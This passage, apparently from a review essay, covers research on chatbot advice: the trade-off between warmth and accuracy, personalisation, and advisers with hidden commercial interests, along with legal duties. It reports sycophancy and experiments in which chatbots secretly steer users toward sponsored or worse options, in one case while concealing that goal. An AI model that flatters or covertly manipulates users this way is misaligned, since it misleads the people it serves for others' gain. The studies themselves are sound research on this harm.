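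where *d* is the share of users who mention the detail, *a* is the chance that the chatbot then gives the right advice, and W and N stand for the warm and neutral versions. Suppose the neutral version is right 80% of the time once it has the detail, and warmth costs 8.6 points, as it did on average for Ibrahim and colleagues' medical questions. If half of users mention the detail to the neutral version, about 56% would have to mention it to the warm one to make up for the lost accuracy.

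A sympathetic tone might well produce an increase that large when the symptom is embarrassing. Kirk and colleagues found only a small effect on comfort, but their participants were not deciding whether to reveal anything in particular. Greater comfort could also help people seek care. In the interviews about self-diagnosis described earlier, some people who tended to avoid doctors said AI had persuaded them to see one, though the interviews could not show whether its tone was the reason.

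The argument has two problems. A chatbot can obtain much of the missing information by asking for it, as Breda and colleagues' study of symptom interviews showed, and asking need not make it less accurate. The people most likely to open up to a sympathetic chatbot may also be those in distress, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth increased models' mistakes most for such people.

### Whether a chatbot can be both warm and accurate

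Shi and colleagues tried training models to vary their tone with the task. They prepared 4,803 examples with direct replies to questions about mathematics and law, professional replies about medicine and safety, firm replies to users who invited flattery or agreement, and warm replies to people who needed emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on warm replies to all of those questions.

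On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training with a varied tone raised one model's score by 20 points and lowered the other two by 8 and 6. Sycophancy was harder to remove. The varied training more than doubled the share of cases in which the Llama model avoided sycophancy, from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model was still sycophantic in about nine cases out of ten.

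This approach also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because it gives medical questions a professional tone and emotional ones a warm tone, and some questions are both. A woman frightened by a sudden headache at night needs reassurance and an accurate warning in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

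In *FIGS*, telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but seven of them then failed more often to validate users who deserved it. Such a failure is also bad advice, for example when a chatbot casts doubt on a person's correct decision to leave an abusive partner. On a smaller set of conversations, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of the four models tested.

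Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. They train models partly on the ratings people give after short conversations, and Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the adviser that took their side. Collecting ratings after several weeks might weaken this incentive but not remove it. After four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants still found the relationship-seeking chatbot more engaging than the cold one, but by a much smaller margin than at first.

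The experiments on personal conflicts show that a single reply can be friendly and still tell people they are wrong. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the disagreeing replies in the tone of a close friend, and people who read them were about as willing to repair the relationship as those who read the neutral version. But the researchers had already decided what each reply should conclude. A chatbot talking to a distressed user has to reach the unwelcome conclusion by itself, which is where the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests most often failed.

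## Whether advice tailored to the user is followed more

Besides adjusting its tone, a chatbot can *personalise* its advice by fitting it to what it knows about the user, such as their demographics, answers to questions or past chats. People might follow personalised advice more often because it suits them better, or only because it sounds as if it does.

### Relevance and appeal

Suppose a retired bus driver asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. If the chatbot has his medication list and it includes a blood thinner, the right advice changes: he shouldn't take ibuprofen without asking a doctor or pharmacist, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. If the chatbot knows about his old job, it can compare his knee to worn suspension. This may hold his attention, but it would do so equally well if the advice were wrong.

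Health researchers made a similar distinction before people began asking chatbots for advice. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) note that some tailoring only tells people that a message is relevant to them, for instance by using their name. Other tailoring gives people relevant information, for instance by sending arguments for eating fruit only to those who say they don't eat it.

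Personal details that only make advice more appealing can still help, since a patient who reads a warning because it has his name on it is better off than one who ignores it. But users may struggle to tell whether such details make the advice more relevant or only more appealing. A chatbot that writes "given your blood pressure" may have used the reading to choose its advice, or may only have mentioned it.

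### How a chatbot learns about its user

The simplest source of information for tailoring advice is the user's own message. Developers can also add information about the user to the model's prompt before the user types anything, such as saved preferences, questionnaire answers, data from connected apps or notes on earlier conversations.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that tailored a chatbot's advice in two ways. For one group, an AI model turned each participant's survey answers into a short written profile for the chatbot, so that a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". For another group, a model summarised the conversations so far at the end of each day, and the chatbot was given the summary the next day. Both methods changed only the text the chatbot worked from.

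A model can also infer things the user never stated. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, posts on Reddit and Twitter, and pictures people had liked on Flickr. These guesses can be wrong, and users cannot correct a guess they don't know about. Most of the experiments described below gave the AI facts that participants had provided, so we can learn little from them about the effects of inference.

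### A trial of personal advice

The best evidence on whether people act on tailored advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it and then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

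The researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4o had the participant's demographics and survey answers, whether its instructions asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether those instructions emphasised safety. This produced eight groups. A ninth, the control group, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

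In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the advice. Of the three factors, only giving GPT-4o personal information reliably made a difference, raising the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in every 24. GPT-4o gave no more suggestions when it had this information, so participants were not simply choosing from a longer list. Luettgau and colleagues think the information made the advice more practical and useful, which is plausible, but they did not test whether the advice suited people better.

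In the control group, where people had only discussed their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which makes the 75.6% figure less striking. Nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have misremembered, given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or already been planning to do what GPT-4o suggested. Existing plans probably don't account for every case, since people were more likely to follow advice they found surprising.

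An AI grader rated the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people whose advice was rated high or very high stakes said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more is at stake. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated trend was slightly downward and fell just short of statistical significance, and most of the problems people raised were fairly minor. Following high-stakes advice is also a mistake only if the advice is bad.

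Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice on a personal problem had lower well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. People whose chatbot had their personal information had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the control group.

Participants also used a filtered version of GPT-4o. A second model screened every reply, and GPT-4o replaced those flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply without the filter. That rate is low, but the participants were not in crisis and mostly did not need technical medical advice.

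A four-point rise could be good or bad, depending on why it happened. The table applies the trial's two rates to 1,000 people, using invented figures for how often the advice is right. People are assumed to follow right and wrong advice equally often.

| What the chatbot does with personal information | Advice that is right | People who follow right advice | People who follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
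| Has none | 80% | 589 | 147 |
| Makes the advice more appealing | 80% | 622 | 155 |
| Makes the advice more appealing and more accurate | 90% | 699 | 78 |

Making advice more appealing without making it more accurate increases both kinds of reliance in the same proportion. In this example, most of the benefit comes from improved accuracy, which the trial did not measure.

### When only the wording changes

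*Personalized to Persuade* tested the effect of appeal almost in isolation. Its 407 UK participants read about a fictional city that was considering a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside to cover the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the recommended budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, they answered both questions again.

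The assistant gave every participant the same counterarguments. For some, it explained them with analogies and terms from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. It also added greetings, praise and emojis for some participants. About a quarter of the participants got both the tailored explanations and the friendly additions, and about a quarter got neither.

The neutral assistant that made no personal references was the most persuasive. With either personal references or warmth alone, confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less. An assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as one with neither.

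None of this detectably changed what people decided. In each group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, but this imbalance suggests that the assistant had a large influence whatever its style. The fictional budget had no right answer, so there is no way to tell whether the decisions got better or worse.

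Personal references may have backfired because they added about 21 words unrelated to flooding, and irrelevant detail can weaken an argument. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, neither personal references nor warmth had a significant effect on its own. But length cannot explain why personal references did no harm when the assistant was also warm. The researchers suggest that such references may fit a friendly style but clash with a formal one.

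The paper also cites two experiments that fit the distinction between relevance and appeal. In one, people were more likely to agree with an AI in two of three tasks when the explanations were based on their own decision criteria. In the other, people relied less on an AI that imitated the way their own social group speaks.

### Five days of tailored advice

A single conversation gives people little time to get used to a chatbot that has personal information about them. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had a profile based on a survey, summaries of the previous days' conversations, or no personal information.

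After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less inclined than the third group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know its user too soon may feel intrusive. This cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. According to a footnote in the paper, both personalised chatbots also had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and these may have caused the difference.

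Willingness to take advice rose in every group over the week. In the group without personalisation, it rose by about 0.3 points, nearly as much as the initial gaps of 0.34 and 0.39 between groups. It rose faster in the survey group, which closed about half of its gap. All three groups also came to find the chatbot more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it, at about the same rate. Repeated use therefore seems to have mattered more than tailoring, but the researchers did not plan the advice-taking analysis in advance or correct it for the number of outcomes they examined.

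At the end of the week, participants sorted through AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. If that difference holds up, it would mean the group relied on the AI more appropriately, but this result was also uncorrected.

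People in the memory group also told the chatbot more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures in their messages grew faster than in the group without personalisation, though they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A chatbot with a memory might therefore collect more personal information than its users realise.

Over the week, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but people in the survey group did not. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the chatbots caused this change.

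### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people do not choose to send. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, argued against one of their opinions on a topic such as education or social media. The model received the measurements in two of the conversations. Participants did not learn that it could receive them until after the second conversation.

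In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. The average shift was 0.57 points larger with the measurements, on a seven-point scale.

These are large effects for such a small study, and the measurements may not have caused them. The model received the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The researchers removed both together, so a chatbot with the same instructions and made-up heart rates might have done as well. In a pilot, judges saw far more adaptation to emotion in replies based on both than in those based on the instructions alone, but this does not show that the model inferred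 anyone's emotions correctly. The replies with sensing also contained fewer questions, and a more assertive chatbot may be more persuasive.

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. Knowing about hidden adaptation might therefore change what people think of a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. However, participants always learned about the sensing halfway through, so Wei and colleagues could not separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the two earlier conversations.

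### Political and charity appeals

Most research on AI personalisation is about persuasion, in which the AI argues for a position that someone else has chosen. The best-known positive result comes from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents had six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

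GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent without them, raising the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, and this comparison isolates the effect of personalisation.

That last result came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The study therefore does not establish that personalisation helped, though a large benefit remains possible.

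A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to change their minds. All three methods of personalisation used participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used details such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Some of the models' claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

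Personalisation can look more effective than it is when a study lacks a suitable comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be the AI's most effective strategy. When they added a chatbot that did not personalise its answers in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference between it and the personalised version.

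Tailoring has produced more favourable results in short written messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones across four studies with 1,788 participants.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found a benefit from tailoring in one charity experiment but not in the other. In each, more than 600 Americans read six appeals from cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities. The appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, tailored to a different kind of person, or generic.

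In the first experiment, well-matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, while mismatched ones raised less. In the second, well-matched appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, but the human writers were new, and this time they wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Their appeals may have been better matched, though the benefit of matching did not differ significantly between human and AI appeals. In the second experiment, readers found the AI's matched and generic appeals almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its mismatched ones less so (4.55).

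Tailored health messages also had a mixed record before chatbots. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* describes a trial in Iran in which neither tailored nor untailored text messages affected blood sugar in people with diabetes.

### Why the results differ

The studies tailored advice in different ways. In the UK trial, GPT-4o could use personal information to change what it recommended, whereas the flood-barrier assistant had to make the same arguments to everyone. A political chatbot falls in between, because it can choose arguments to suit the listener but has to reach the conclusion it was given. This difference would explain why personal information helped in the UK trial but not with the flood-barrier assistant, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of tailoring directly.

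A study needs about 1,700 people with personalisation and 1,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the UK trial (73.6% against 77.7%). The flood-barrier study found no effect on decisions, but it had about 200 people in each group, so its result does not contradict the trial. The trial had only about 1,000 in each group at follow-up, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

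Researchers also measured different outcomes. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a study in which personalised AI health advice increased people's trust, which in turn increased their intention to adopt the advice. Intentions and ratings may be easier to change than decisions. In the flood-barrier study, style affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions about the budget.

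The choice of personal facts may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* summarises the view of the psychologists Teeny and Matz that tailoring to demographic facts will not help if people don't attach much importance to them, and that personality or moral values are a better basis. This could help explain why Matz and colleagues found a benefit where others did not. Matz and colleagues also used short messages, so a well-chosen appeal may have had more effect than it would in a conversation full of evidence.

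Consumer chatbots can accumulate far more information than any of these experiments used, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that their four-point increase may be a lower bound. It could be, if a longer history lets a chatbot give more suitable advice, but a longer history also contains more outdated information. If the retired bus driver started taking a blood thinner last month and the chatbot is working from last year's medication list, it may tell him that ibuprofen is safe with everything he takes. He will have more reason to believe this advice than if the chatbot had not mentioned his medicines.

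## Advisers with interests of their own and the duties they lack

A chatbot can have accurate, up-to-date information about a user and still give bad advice if somebody else is paying for that advice. Suppose the retired bus driver asks what would help his sore knee, and the chatbot recommends a brand of supplement that costs £30 a month. The reply could be word for word the same whether the supplement is a sensible choice, the model made a mistake, or the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

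It matters whether the bad advice was an honest mistake or someone paid to slant it. Some honest mistakes would cost him money and others would save it, and the developer usually gains by fixing them. Slanted advice errs in favour of whoever paid for it, and they gain for as long as it continues. Finding out that the advice was bad may not reveal the cause, since Jones and colleagues' participants could not tell a mistaken chatbot from a deceitful one.

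People also suspect honest systems. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment in which researchers planted corrupted sources in a decision-support AI and instructed it to reframe the evidence it retrieved. This cut people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Even after a disclosure, only 60% of the manipulated system's users recognised the manipulation, and the false-positive rate was 30%. At these rates, if one system in ten were manipulated, 33 of 100 users would suspect manipulation, and only 6 of them would be right.

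### An experiment with two funds

To measure the harm done by a hidden interest, researchers need a decision with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, created one with two imaginary funds that tracked the same index. Participants first chose how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between provider A, which charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B, which charged 6 units and 3%. The final value of an investment of *x* units per period was

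(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × index growth

Index growth was the same for both providers, so only the first two terms determined which was better. For someone investing 50 units, A gave 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B gave 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing 100, A gave 89.2 and B gave 91.2. A was better for anyone who invested up to 66 units, and B for anyone who invested more.

Some investors got no advice. Others consulted one of four advisers: a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, the same chatbot presented as their bank's, another participant, or a participant who worked as a financial adviser. Each adviser promoted a randomly assigned provider. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider. With the chatbot presented as the bank's, the money went to a participant who played the bank.

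| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The bad advice did not come from a lack of ability, since the model correctly identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally.

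Lay advisers clearly had less influence than the bank's chatbot, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors consulted one. When both promoted the worse fund, the chatbot's lead over professionals was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

Investors were only slightly less satisfied with bad advice than with good advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Customer ratings would therefore give a company only a weak signal of bad advice.

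The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) suggests that AI can talk even financially capable people out of good choices. Among investors for whom option B was better, who on average knew more about finance, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did so after a chatbot promoted option A. However, about 72% of the investors for whom A was better also chose B when they had no advice. Greubel and colleagues raise the possibility that many people in both groups simply picked the lower percentage fee. If so, many of the "capable" investors chose correctly without a good reason, which makes it less surprising that the chatbot could sway them.

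Investors also had little to lose, because under the experiment's payment rules choosing the worse fund cost them at most about 9 pence on average. Some may have followed the chatbot because working out the fees was not worth the trouble. A real saver could lose thousands of pounds to higher fees over 30 years and might check more carefully, though a small annual percentage can look as unimportant as 9 pence.

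### Hidden aims outside finance

In another randomised experiment, 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about money and emotional matters, such as how to resolve a conflict. Some talked to a neutral AI agent, some to one that secretly favoured a particular option, and some to one that also had a set of psychological tactics. The researchers recorded whether people rated the secretly favoured option above the best one.

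They reported the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In financial decisions, the agents with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring the favoured option by 5.24 without the tactics and by 7.96 with them. In emotional decisions, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71, in the same order.

These figures are odds ratios, so they do not mean that people were five to eight times as likely to be misled. If 20% of those who talked to the neutral agent would have preferred the favoured option anyway, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 5.24 gives odds of 1.31, or about 57%, and multiplying by 7.96 gives about 67%. In the emotional decisions, the share would rise to between 58% and 59%.

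The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics made the agents more effective overall. A company may therefore be able to steer its users simply by instructing an agent what to favour, without any expertise in manipulation. But the study was small and the choices had no real consequences for participants, so it is better evidence that steering can work than of how often it would work in a real purchase or quarrel.

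### What disclosure changes

In the fund experiment, the researchers told investors that the participant playing the bank would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but this disclosure did not weaken the chatbot's influence. A random draw had picked the provider the chatbot promoted, so its recommendation carried no information about which provider was better. A perfectly rational investor who knew this would have ignored the recommendation and looked only at the arithmetic. Investors did not know about the draw, the size of the bonus or which choice would trigger it, however, so the disclosure gave them a reason to be suspicious but little idea of how to respond.

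A more specific disclosure also had little effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
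| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them but hid its intent | 40.7% |

The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot promoted books without labels or a warning, fewer than a quarter of participants reported noticing any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive but made its bias even harder to detect.

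The sponsored titles were a random sample, so on average they were as good as the others, and a reader who saw the label could still sensibly choose one. After the researchers revealed everything, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books. The harm would be greater if the sponsored product were a knee supplement, which might be useless.

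The European Union's new disclosure rule requires much less than these labels did. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice the week before the rule took effect, with 1,500 UK adults who discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. In every group, 98–99% of participants knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information.

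A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Unlike the "Sponsored" label, this notice may have worked because it revealed an attempt to deceive, but the experiments also differed in subject and method. Few companies would volunteer such a notice, and users would have to trust the company to write it honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

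Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request for a table, about thirty tokens long, removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested. It did not work for harmful sponsored products, where the user is not choosing between similar items that a table can compare. Users also have to suspect a problem before they can use this method to avoid it.

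### Advertising in consumer chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, in the United States in February 2026. By October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company put its weekly users at over 1.2 billion.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free and cheap Go tiers see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive tiers do not. OpenAI labels the ads, separates them from the answer, and says they do not influence it. Advertisers get total views and clicks but not the conversations. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

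ChatGPT's ads are chosen partly by what the user is talking about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model processes the conversation and selects candidate ads, separately from the system that writes the reply. OpenAI said in a February post that the choice also drew on past chats, but Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that it does not. The accounts may differ because the policy changed or because users can control personalisation in their settings.

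If the system works as OpenAI describes, ChatGPT's ads resemble the second row of the book table more than the third. Listing sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, and most of the effect appeared only when the chatbot argued for them. There is no evidence here that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers, but users cannot check this from a conversation. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak reassurance because trust would also hold steady if the answers were biased and nobody noticed.

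OpenAI has loosened its rules on ChatGPT ads near medical, legal and financial topics. In February it said that ads could not appear near health topics. Its help page now rules them out near *personal* health, while allowing some health and finance companies to advertise. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that since April the company has no longer blocked ads by default where people seek medical, legal or financial advice, though it still blocks them in sensitive conversations. In one set of tests, ads appeared on about 29% of the commercial healthcare prompts.

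Eligible health advertisers include insurers, dentists, urgent-care clinics and sellers of supplements, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI approves them one at a time. It does not accept ads for legal advice or court-related services. The February post still carried the older, stricter promise in August, which would have misinformed users who read it. The new line is also hard to draw, because the bus driver's question about his knee concerns his personal health but is also one that a supplement company would pay to appear beside.

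Commissions create a different conflict, because the company earns money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that ChatGPT would consider whether merchants offered in-chat checkout when ranking sellers of the same product. OpenAI's stated reason was convenience, which buyers may well want, but this ranking factor also favours sellers who pay the fee. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and paid product placement.

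### What doctors, lawyers and financial advisers owe

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. Greubel and colleagues cite research on insurance agents on commission who recommended policies that were worse in every respect than an available alternative. They also cite evidence that some financial advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. Those advisers were apparently sincere, so clients of human advisers can also find it hard to tell a mistake from a sales pitch. The main difference is that human professionals have legal duties that do not depend on what the client notices.

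A professional's duty of loyalty restricts conflicts of interest. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer whose own interests are likely to limit the work done for a client must decline the case unless the client gives informed consent in writing and the lawyer reasonably believes they can still do the job properly. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a doctor must tell patients about financial or research interests that may affect medical judgement. The doctor had been developing a valuable cell line from his patient's tissue. An AI provider has no comparable general duty to its users. It may promise independence in a policy, and regulators can pursue a company that breaks such a promise, but the company can also rewrite the policy.

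*Competence* is required to enter these professions and to stay in them. Regulators check training before they issue a licence and can later revoke it. Courts compare a doctor's treatment with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. AI developers have the advantage of being able to test a model on far more cases than any doctor will see in a lifetime, but no licensing body decides whether a general-purpose chatbot may answer a question about chest pain.

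Confidentiality also differs. American courts have not always protected conversations with a chatbot about legal problems as they would protect conversations with a lawyer. OpenAI says it keeps chats from advertisers, but that promise is narrower than a professional's duty of confidentiality.

The last difference is liability. Patients and clients can sue for malpractice, and under the model rules lawyers cannot limit this liability in advance unless the client has independent advice. Chatbot companies usually disclaim professional advice in their terms of service and cap what they will pay. Courts do not always enforce such terms, and an injured user may have other claims, such as that the product was defective. But the user has to establish which rules apply before arguing that the advice was careless.

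In finance, such duties can apply to software. Greubel and colleagues explain that under EU law, a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts and assess whether the fund is suitable, just as it would with a human adviser. Recommending only a provider, as the chatbot in their experiment did, may fall outside these rules. In the United States, the standard also depends on what the firm does and how it is regulated. Brokers cannot meet their standard by disclosure alone, and the securities regulator has said that recommending a costlier product over an otherwise equal one is not in a customer's best interest.

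The AI Act adds little to this. Its ban on manipulative AI applies only under demanding conditions, including significant harm, and the Act does not list personalised investment advice as high-risk.

### Whether AI companies should be fiduciaries

A *fiduciary* is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first in a matter entrusted to them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending the idea to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that users depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can see little of what they do, much like a doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients. Since the companies also invite trust, he concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. He did not consider making money from personal data a breach in itself,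 but inviting people's trust and then using their information against them would be.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such duties would clash with the duties company directors owe to shareholders. If a company earns its money by selling access to its users' attention, loyalty to users would threaten its business, so Khan and Pozen expected courts to enforce only a weak version of that loyalty. They also worried that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting targeted advertising. Balkin answered that directors have to pursue profit within the law, and the law can require them to put users first.

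Both sides were writing about social media and search, and chatbots change the argument. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement is seeking advice, so the comparison with a lawyer is closer than it was for someone scrolling through photographs. Khan and Pozen's objection is also weaker when users subscribe, because they are then the paying customers. It still largely applies to people who use a free service with ads, who are likely to include many of those who cannot afford a professional.

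A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce, because an investigator couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether anyone had paid for the bad advice. They would also need the chatbot's instructions and the company's contracts. It is also not always clear what loyalty requires. Many users would call a chatbot loyal for taking their side in a quarrel, even if this left them less willing to apologise.

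Greubel and colleagues propose a narrower rule that avoids some of these problems. If two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the customer with less money, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records a reason specific to that customer. An auditor could check this by comparing the products, without proving why the chatbot gave the advice. The rule would work for index funds, and perhaps for two brands of the same painkiller, but not for a decision about whether to have knee surgery, because the options differ in too many ways.

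### State rules, lawsuits and supervised prescribing

American states have mostly started with the simpler problem of AI systems presented as licensed professionals. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois went further in 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work.

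A rule against false titles prevents one kind of deception, but it does not cover a chatbot that says it is not a doctor and then gives detailed medical advice. People judged unlabelled GPT-3 answers to be as trustworthy as doctors' answers, so the title may not be what persuades them. A ban on a whole service, like the Illinois law, closes this gap, but it also removes help from people who have no therapist.

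State governments are also testing whether existing law makes AI companies liable. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that month that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

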